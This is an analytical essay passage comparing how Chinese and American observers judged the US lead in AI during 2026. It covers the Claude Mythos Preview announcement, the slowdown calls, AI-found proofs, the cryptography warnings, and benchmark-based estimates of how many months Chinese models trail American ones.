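Even if Shen is right about a bubble, the American lead could outlast it. A crash would slow new spending, but it would not make existing models worse. Other companies would buy the failed investors' data centres and power lines cheaply and hire the trained engineers.

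Caixin Global's July commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) goes further and treats the bubble as an American advantage. Its machine-written digest names no author, so it cannot count as a university scholar's view, but it is the bluntest Chinese case for a lasting American lead. According to the digest, private investors tend to spend too little on AI because AI companies capture only part of the value they create, and the rest goes to their customers and the wider economy. In the United States, an overexcited stock market makes up the shortfall, and AI investment accounted for nearly half of economic growth in the first quarter of 2026.

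China has no such boom, according to the digest. American export controls limit what its companies can buy, cheap labour weakens the incentive to automate, and a long property slump has depressed expected profits. The commentary warns that China risks "permanent technological obsolescence" if investment stays low. It calls for state funds and bank credit to fill the gap, and acknowledges that some of the money will be wasted.

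The argument for more investment is stronger than the warning that the American lead could become permanent. If AI companies cannot keep most of the value they create, some of it will reach other countries through published methods, cheaper services and models that anyone can download. This leads investors to spend too little, but it also makes it harder for the leading country to keep its advantage. China could still fall badly behind in chips and data centres, which are much harder to copy than a training method.

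## Chinese reactions to American announcements in 2026

In 2026 American AI companies made several large claims about models that hardly anyone in China could use. Chinese engineers, security experts and officials mostly accepted Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, and in September a minister named the model in print as a danger. Experts quoted in the Party press dismissed American calls to slow AI down as a way to contain China. Actions are better evidence of what Chinese institutions believed than comments like these, which required little commitment, but most of the actions that have become public required little commitment too.

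### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 16-year-old flaw in the media library FFmpeg. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It set up a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical infrastructure.

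Chinese technology media took the announcement seriously. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, describes a mood of "slightly-grudging esteem", even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". A pseudonymous writer for the technology site GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model, but said nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged the danger correctly.

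Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, took the claim seriously but distrusted the motive. Its writer joked that "collecting protection money makes money too" and imagined Anthropic ranking customers by their payments and values. More seriously, the article argued that developers who trail the leaders have been able to assume that any leading model will soon be on sale. If the leaders stop selling their best models, the others can't distill them and may not even find out how those models solve problems.

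Anthropic planned to charge approved users $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart reasoned that only a large jump in ability could support a new price band. It put the increase over Claude Opus 4.6 at 67%, but it seems to have used the price of an older Opus model. Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, so the new price was five times as high, which strengthens the account's argument.

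Security specialists worried more about the consequences. An anonymous researcher told the Chinese outlet X.PIN that if everything in Anthropic's technical post was true, half the people in internet security "should just jump into a river". The researcher then admitted to exaggerating, saying that the published flaws would not let anyone empty a user's Alipay account, but that AI could let people with little skill attempt attacks that used to take experts months.

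Analysts in China at IDC, a market research company, focused on who had access to Mythos. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use a lot of open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. The analysts argued that Glasswing members could learn of those flaws early, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own and would stay exposed for longer. This is partly right, but Chinese users can also install a fix once an open-source project publishes it, so being left out delays the repair but does not prevent it. However, a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes users who are slow to install it more vulnerable than before.

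By June, policy analysts were also commenting. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, written for foreign readers, Li Yan (2026) said that leading models had made a "generational leap" in reasoning and finding vulnerabilities. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. Li called the restricted release an "exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed technology it could control itself. The article's evidence about the model came from Anthropic's disclosure and *The Economist*, the source of the phrase "Mythos moment".

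Later that month Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era. He said that China needed its own system for cyber attack and defence, and then pitched his company's, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026).

The most senior Chinese official to publicly accept the American claims was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a signed article published on 13 September in the journal of China's internet regulator. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reported that Chen wrote that the models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws, develop malware and turn both into weapons. Chen called the change a "disruptive upgrade". He did not accuse anyone of using either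 model against China, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

Zhou Li's essay appeared ten days later, with the cybersecurity benchmark on which a Chinese model beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Within two weeks, Chinese officials could read both that Mythos was a grave threat and that China had overtaken its successor on a test of similar skills. Chen was warning about what attackers could do and Zhou was reporting progress, so each chose evidence that suited his subject.

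Most of those who accepted Anthropic's claim had something to gain from it. Zhou Hongyi sells security products, Li was arguing for self-reliance, and Chen runs a ministry whose importance grows with the threat. The engineers' reaction is more persuasive because many of them had used earlier Claude models in their daily work, and they had little reason to flatter a company that refuses to serve them.

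### Judging a model from outside

Chinese institutes usually judge an American model by testing it, but they could not test Mythos. Even in Japan, Sudo (2026) wrote in *AI「アラート地獄」に落ちるな*, a column for the newspaper *Nikkei*, that only fragments were known about the model's abilities and that this secrecy seemed to be adding to the alarm.

Outsiders could check part of the claim. On 21 April Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws found with Mythos's help. Firefox is open-source, so Chinese engineers can study those fixes and judge how serious the flaws were. But they can't see how many false alarms Mythos raised, how much help it had from people or how much computing it used. Anthropic also said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but companies normally keep such flaws secret until they are fixed.

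Sudo also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at cyber tasks. Chinese analysts with access to GPT-5.5 could therefore use it as a rough stand-in for Mythos, but they would have to trust a British government body's finding, and OpenAI's safeguards would probably block many of the tests they would want to run.

Each piece of evidence should change an analyst's mind only as far as it is more likely under a true claim than under a false one:

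odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that a company's claimed breakthrough is real. If a company with a real breakthrough might make the announcement 80% of the time, and one that only wanted publicity might make it 40% of the time, the announcement raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Hundreds of real fixes are harder to produce for show. If they are three times as likely when the claim is true, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the fixes should have counted for more than the announcement.

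People who knew what Chinese users had done with Claude may have found the claim of a stronger model even easier to believe. Days before Chen's article came out, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for vulnerabilities automatically. Martin wrote that the group had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

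It is also possible that someone in China used Mythos. O'Brien, summarising a report by the news site Semafor in *China may have accessed Mythos*, writes that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access. If it had, part of the Chinese state might know far more about the model than any of China's public commentators, and would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### What China did about Mythos

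A government or company does not have to be convinced of a threat to prepare for it. It makes sense to take a precaution when:

chance that the threat is real > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

A security review that costs 1 million yuan and would prevent a loss of 50 million is worth doing if the chance of that loss is above 2%. Such a review therefore shows only that its sponsors had not ruled out the threat. Replacing the open-source software in every state bank would show a much stronger belief in the threat, because it would cost far more.

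In the earliest known official or semi-official step, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic at a closed meeting in Singapore in April to let China use Mythos, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retold a *New York Times* report, said American officials were almost certain that Beijing had approved the request. If they were right, Beijing thought the model was worth asking for, even though asking meant admitting that China had nothing as good. But the request was also an easy way to check the claim about Mythos, so it doesn't show that Beijing had already accepted it.

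In May the Chinese security company NSFOCUS published a response plan, *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), which outlined what Mythos could do and made suggestions for defenders and software developers. Another Chinese security firm claimed that its AI could find vulnerabilities on a scale close to Mythos's, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Both companies could have made money from alarm about Mythos whether or not they thought it was justified.

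Bloomberg reported on 4 August, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials privately feared America could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. In *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, Stan (2026) contrasted this worry with China's public campaign for open and cheap AI. The Bloomberg report is a rare chance to compare private belief with public statements. Here the two agreed, since Chen published much the same fear nearly six weeks later.

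Officials had also drawn up countermeasures, including sanctions and trade restrictions on American AI companies. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* added that Beijing had no immediate plans to use these measures and was preparing them in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The plans are therefore better evidence of Chinese fears about American trade policy than of how good officials thought Mythos was.

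On 30 August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian set conditions for government talks on AI, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account wrote that Washington would first have to prove that American companies followed the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also accused Claude of secretly monitoring users, and said the two sides must jointly separate real security threats from "mere technological competition". Less than a month later the two presidents discussed AI at the White House and set up a new dialogue, so Beijing apparently did not insist on the conditions.

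The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework. The framework covers agents and robots and treats "loss of control" as a core risk, but it is guidance without legal force. A document like this takes months to draft, and Martin reports no link between it and Mythos. No procurement rule or chip policy change citing Mythos has come to light either. Chinese officials certainly worried about the model, but they don't seem to have done much in response, at least in public.

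### The September calls for a slowdown

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development of their most advanced models for safety reasons, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Amodei also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September to a reporter's question about the proposed slowdown and Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo said that spreading threat narratives and stirring up confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). He did not comment on whether AI companies should slow down.

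Experts quoted in *Global Times* about ten days later were blunter. The Russian news agency Sputnik reprinted the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, saw the calls for a slowdown as a way to pressure China and stop competitors from catching up. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies that had invested heavily without gaining an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, blamed America's habit of assuming that others would treat it as it would treat them.

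They had a point, since Amodei had combined the slowdown with demands for tighter controls on China. But *Global Times* gave the same explanation for Americans who opposed a slowdown, such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. If both supporting and opposing a slowdown count as containment, no American position could be evidence against the theory.

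An American slowdown without new controls would help China. The gap in scores would shrink even if the time lag stayed the same, and Chinese developers might also have time to shorten the lag. Chinese experts who took the offer at face value would therefore have had good reason to welcome it. Ma answered that nobody would keep the promise. In the passages quoted, neither he nor the others said whether they thought the dangers Amodei described were real.

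China's internet regulator named loss of control as a core risk in its new framework, although some American observers have concluded that Beijing does not share those fears. VandeHei wrote for Axios that China's leaders worry much less about rogue AI than about AI turning against the regime. Chen's list, from the day before the framework, is consistent with this because it puts political security first and cyberattacks second, but the framework shows that VandeHei overstated the difference.

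The foreign ministry later became less dismissive. On 26 September, two days after the presidents met, it said that they had discussed AI in depth (*Beijing News* 新京报, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). On 8 December a reporter asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had said the industry should not pause without a global agreement that included China. Mao did not say whether China would agree, but she called for timely measures to prevent a loss of control and for talks at the United Nations and other multilateral bodies (Zhang Han, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？外交部回应*, 2026).

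Mao's answer was friendlier to the idea of AI safety than Guo's had been, but she had also been asked a friendlier question, and she did not commit China to anything. The Chinese government would probably have little interest in a joint slowdown if it thought it was about to take the lead, but it might be just as reluctant if it feared being locked into second place. Her answer is therefore hard to read as a judgement of the American lead.

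### Proofs found by AI

Between September and November, American AI systems solved several famous open problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, in September. In October its AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, with Claude.

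A rival can check results like these without using the model. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians at a university in Beijing could run the same check without trusting Anthropic, though they would still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it to make sure the computer had checked the right thing.

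Chinese analysts can't tell from a correct proof how many attempts failed, how much computing it took or how much Alpöge contributed by guiding the approach. OpenAI's account that about 10,000 agents found its Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours is equally hard to check. A Chinese ministry would need this information to estimate the American lead, because a model that can prove such theorems with little help is much further ahead than one that needs a gifted mathematician to guide it.

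On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers on cryptography, with formal proofs, and said that an unreleased Claude model had helped find the new mathematics. One paper described a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The newest American encryption standards also rely on lattice mathematics. Lü Qian (2026), in *八家科技巨头联合声明，事关后量子密码学*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, did not question the results but considered them theoretical for now. Lü cited a review group's finding that attacking the current standards this way would need far more computation than known attacks.

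Analysts at the Chinese broker Kaiyuan Securities were more excited. Lü quoted them as saying that AI was now challenging the new generation of encryption standards and that the market for AI security could grow fast. Brokers earn money when clients trade, so this may be partly a sales pitch. Neither view covers the Riemann proof or the other famous problems, or shows what Chinese mathematicians or ministries thought of them.

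### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and they withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

Chinese journalists had been trying to work out what was happening since 2 December, when American security agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some existing cryptography. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Zhidx (智东西) described the warning and then Anthropic's four papers in *AI逼近密码防线，惊动美国政府，OpenAI、Anthropic等8巨头紧急发声* (2026). Lü also connected the warning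 to the papers, and reassured readers that the research could not yet break the standards in use.

The companies then said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the papers, as Zhidx reported on 6 December in *突发！OpenAI、Anthropic再联发声明* (2026). Lü may have been right about the papers, but both outlets had looked at the wrong discovery, even though they reasoned sensibly from public documents. Chinese government analysts who relied on the same documents could easily have made the same mistake.

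Some in the Chinese press had already questioned American motives. On 25 November Yicai asked in a headline whether talk of models supposedly too powerful to release was a warning or marketing. But coverage of the cryptography statement was mostly straightforward. Xinhua's *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026) led with what the two companies had said. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), in *OpenAI、Anthropic又共同发声了，互联网即将暴露一大批风险？* (2026), accepted that the weaknesses affected some systems in use, because official statements had confirmed it. Outsiders did not know which algorithms were involved, how badly the discoveries weakened them or whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses in practice.

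Official American confirmation might not convince a Chinese official. The NSA once promoted a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that cryptographers later concluded had a back door, so Beijing has reason to be suspicious when the agency urges everyone to change their encryption. American actions are stronger evidence than the statements, because the NSA and both companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble for a bluff. The NSA was telling the owners of the most sensitive US systems to start an expensive migration, and both companies were speeding up their own.

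Press coverage in the first few days reported no official Chinese response, though a ministry or the cryptography regulator may have issued one elsewhere. Official comment may matter less than whether China replaces SM2, its own public-key encryption standard. SM2 relies on elliptic curves, and Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had advised people to assume that all systems using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method, might be affected. If Beijing believes the American claim, it has a strong reason to replace SM2 early in government and banking. Replacing it early would be expensive and hard to hide, and would be much better evidence of belief than anything Chinese officials did about Mythos.

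## How Chinese and American assessments compare

In 2026, American assessors mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the American ones. Chinese assessors who gave a figure of their own mostly said two to six months. The two sides agree that the United States leads and has far more compute, and they disagree most about how much the lead matters.

### CAISI's eight months

The fullest American measurement comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

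CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from exam design, where statisticians use a class's answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(model's level − task's difficulty)/400))

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Under the formula, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for when American models had been at V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

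The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 varied widely by domain. V4 scored 39 percentage points lower in cyber and 33 lower in abstract reasoning, but only 5 or 6 lower in natural sciences and about 2 lower in maths, where both models were close to full marks. In software engineering, it trailed by 7 points on a well-known public test and by 34 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built.

The result depends heavily on the choice of domains. The five shortfalls average 20 points, or about 9 without cyber and abstract reasoning. Each of those two domains counted for a fifth of the total, but CAISI tested V4 on only one benchmark in each, and it estimated the cyber score from only some of the tasks. No one outside CAISI can repeat PortBench. CAISI also gave models a fixed token budget for long tasks, which may have hurt V4 if, like its predecessor V3.2, it needed more tokens than American models to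 do equally good work.

CAISI did take care to be fair. It committed to its tests in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. PortBench may also be a better guide to ability than the public test, because it is private and developers can't easily train for it.

CAISI contrasts its finding with DeepSeek's own benchmark results, which CAISI interprets as showing V4 level with American models that were two months old. This comparison overstates the disagreement, because DeepSeek had said that V4 was three to six months behind. CAISI's stated lag is two to five months longer than that.

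The lag looked shorter by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which implies a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. But this assessment did not test abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest domains, so the change of tests may explain some of the reduction in the lag.

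Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached similar conclusions about cyber capabilities. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest models finished it in six and seven.

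### Epoch AI's index and the autumn releases

Epoch AI uses a similar statistical method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about the same as a Google model released eight months earlier.

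Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates the Chinese lag, although it leaves out China's closed models. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. Gaining 8 points in four months requires a pace of about 24 points a year, so the American companies had probably sped up.

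In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) also distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. By Epoch's method, Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But scaling01 expected Chinese models to take until about March 2027 to reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Nearly everyone quotes the backward-looking figure, though a Chinese planner probably most wants to know the forward-looking one, which is a forecast and much less certain.

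American frontier models then began improving faster. Claude Fable 5 had scored about 160 on the index in June. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. At the old pace, that five-month gain would have taken a year. The gap for a Chinese company that stayed exactly five months behind would have grown from about 6 points to 14.

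K3's preliminary score of 155.5 matched American models from about February. If Chinese developers had released nothing better since July, they would have been more than nine months behind by late November. The lag is presumably shorter, because they have released newer models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the lag is smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out, and it grows by a month every month until the next release.

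Other autumn comparisons also favoured the United States. On 26 November *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks. The next day Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

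### Laboratory heads and officials

The heads of American AI laboratories have said more about the danger of Chinese progress than about how many months separate the two countries. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, so he evidently thinks one is possible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the level of the best available models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

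In June, Elon Musk clashed online with Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, over when China might produce a rival to Fable 5. Tang told him it would happen in 2026, as Shen (2026) reported in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*.

Trump administration officials tend to attribute Chinese results to copying. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration still supported open-source models but threatened to sanction Chinese companies that illicitly trained on the outputs of American models, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP.

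Congress has been more alarmed about the gap itself. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cyber. Their main evidence was an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

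A five-month lag is only slightly shorter than a six-month one, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber. The committees make a stronger point about what a lag of that length now allows. In April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and by the autumn anyone could download a model with some of the same skills. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

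### The assessments side by side

The table pairs judgements made at about the same time, and of the same model where possible.

| Date | Chinese assessor and measure | Chinese result | American assessor and measure | American result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | CAICT, Fangsheng tests | Level in basic abilities, clearly behind in reasoning | Epoch AI, index of benchmarks | DeepSeek V3.2 level with an eight-month-old American model |
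| April–May 2026 | DeepSeek, own estimate for V4 | 3 to 6 months behind | CAISI, nine benchmarks | About 8 months behind |
| April–May 2026 | Yu Xiaohui, update cycles for key technologies | One or two cycles, perhaps 2 to 3.5 months | Chan, overview of benchmarks | Several months or more |
| June–July 2026 | Tang Jie, forecast after GLM-5.2 | China to match Fable 5 in 2026 | CAISI, tests of GLM-5.2 | Level with a six-month-old American model |
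| July 2026 | Moonshot, 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 | Behind two American models | UK AISI and CAISI, simulated network attack | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the best American models |
| September–October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, own estimate | 2 to 3 months behind | VandeHei, own estimate and experts' views | About 6 months behind |
| March and November 2026 | Luo Zhiheng, share of world AI computing capacity | United States 75%, China 15% | Bogaart and colleagues, share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% |

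Zhang, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. He described the remaining gap of two to three months as roughly one generation of models.

Where both sides estimated the lag in months, the American estimate was about twice the Chinese one. The exception is Luo's estimate of seven months, which was probably taken from Epoch AI.

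### Where the two sides agree

Chinese and American assessments of released models agree that American models are ahead, and they mostly agree on where. CAICT found Chinese models level with American ones in basic abilities but behind in reasoning. CAISI found V4 close to the leading models on maths and science exams but far behind on abstract puzzles, hacking and unfamiliar software work. The two used different categories, but both found a larger gap on harder tasks.

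Both sides also suspect that unreleased models make the American lead larger than it looks, though neither can measure the effect. According to one account of his January speech, Tang raised this possibility. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, and thinks that longer safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the true lag.

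American analysts may soon have the same trouble with Chinese models. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model. The House committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Chinese and American assessments are closest on compute, where Chinese developers and American hawks say nearly the same thing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing, a view Alibaba's Lin Junyang would probably share. Estimates of China's computing power could still be too low, because developers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that American officials say DeepSeek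 trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek did not name the chips it used in its technical report.

### Where they diverge

Analysts in both countries see that Chinese models have spread widely, but they describe this in opposite terms. China Daily presented it as a success that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on the marketplace OpenRouter, more than any other model. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and called this a growing dependence. They wrote that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

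The two sides also measure cost differently. The *Qiushi* survey put V4's price at under 1% of GPT-5.5's. CAISI found a much smaller advantage when it compared the cost of completing tasks with V4 and with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Chinese and American assessments differ most over what it would mean to win. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes American laboratories as betting that superior hardware will produce transformative abilities, and China as organised around open development and rapid deployment. The choice of tests can reflect this difference. GDPx, the benchmark that GPT-6.2 Astra led, covers chip design and self-improving AI but deliberately leaves out government and real estate, because its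 makers want to track the fields where the best models matter most. Fudan's governance index, by contrast, gave points for the number of languages a country's models support.

Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Some Chinese scholars make a similar argument about diffusion.

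### Four explanations

Shared data may fully explain why Chinese and American assessments of compute agree, since several of the estimates seem to go back to Epoch AI. It also explains why Chinese newspapers and American analysts quote the same percentages, such as Stanford's 2.7%, which Caixin Global repeated. The Bloomberg Intelligence figures that China Daily quoted seem to be based on the public benchmark LiveBench, judging by *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But CAICT and CAISI ran their own tests and still found a similar pattern, so the agreement about released models is probably real and not just a result of shared data.

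Most of the disagreement about how many months Chinese models are behind comes from the use of different measures. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's. These two estimates, from the same article, differ by as much as Chinese and American estimates usually do. Percentages add to the confusion. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 that month, and it was six months behind on CAISI's tests. Both results are American, but a reader who saw only the percentage would think the race was nearly even.

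The effect of incentives is harder to test, because incentives can explain almost any statement after the fact. CAISI may have reason to exaggerate the American lead, since NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as a key part of efforts to secure and advance American leadership in AI. But a government that wants money and new laws to compete with China could also have reason to play the lead down, as the House committees arguably did. Britain's institute has less at stake, and its figure of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 in cyber is consistent with CAISI's four.

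However, CAISI has been vulnerable to political pressure. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that one head of CAISI had been forced out after four days and another had resigned after three months. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. That omission would be odd if CAISI were biased against China, as alleged, and it doesn't suggest that anyone altered the test scores.

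Tang is a better test case because his public position changed within six months. At a research meeting in January, he said the gap might be widening. In June, when he had a new model to promote, he said China would match Anthropic's best within the year. His incentives could explain the change, but the evidence had also changed, since GLM-5.2 had just been ranked second in the world. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) quotes an analyst who suggested that the January speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. However, their companies were in fact short of chips.

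Different goals help explain why a six-month lag alarms some Americans but leaves many Chinese officials fairly calm. For an official who wants to get AI into factories, the best model from six months ago may be good enough. Different goals can't explain much about test scores, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all advertise their results on the same benchmarks as OpenAI.

### Stressing the other side's strength

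Analysts in both countries often focus on the other's strengths. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), published in the American magazine *Fortune*, contrasted three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile", according to the Associated Press. On the Chinese side, Lin doubted that a Chinese company would take the lead, and the minister of state security warned about two American models by name.

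Many assessments emphasize the strengths of the writer's own country. CAISI stresses the American lead, and *Qiushi* stresses Chinese progress. The writer's job seems to affect the assessment more than nationality does. Security officials and people who want money, chips or new laws tend to describe the rival country as strong, while people who are selling a model or reporting on their own government's policy tend to describe their own country as strong. Zhipu's founder has made both kinds of assessment.

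Each side also quotes boasts and warnings that the other wrote for domestic readers as proof of its own case, which can make the rival look stronger. In September the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* (文化纵横) published a translation of another CNAS report, which put Chinese AI three to 12 months behind but catching up fast. The magazine presented the report in its headline as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts, but cautioned readers in the introduction that the report did not represent objective fact and should be read critically. The House committees similarly quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy on "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" as evidence of Beijing's strategy.

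### Individual opinions and systematic studies

The Chinese judgements in the table come from people who chose to speak, or whom a newspaper chose to quote, so they can't show how common each view is among Chinese experts. To measure that, a study would need a sample chosen by a rule, such as every article on American AI in certain journals over two years. At least two readers would then classify each article independently, for example by whether it describes the gap as growing or shrinking, and check how often they agreed.

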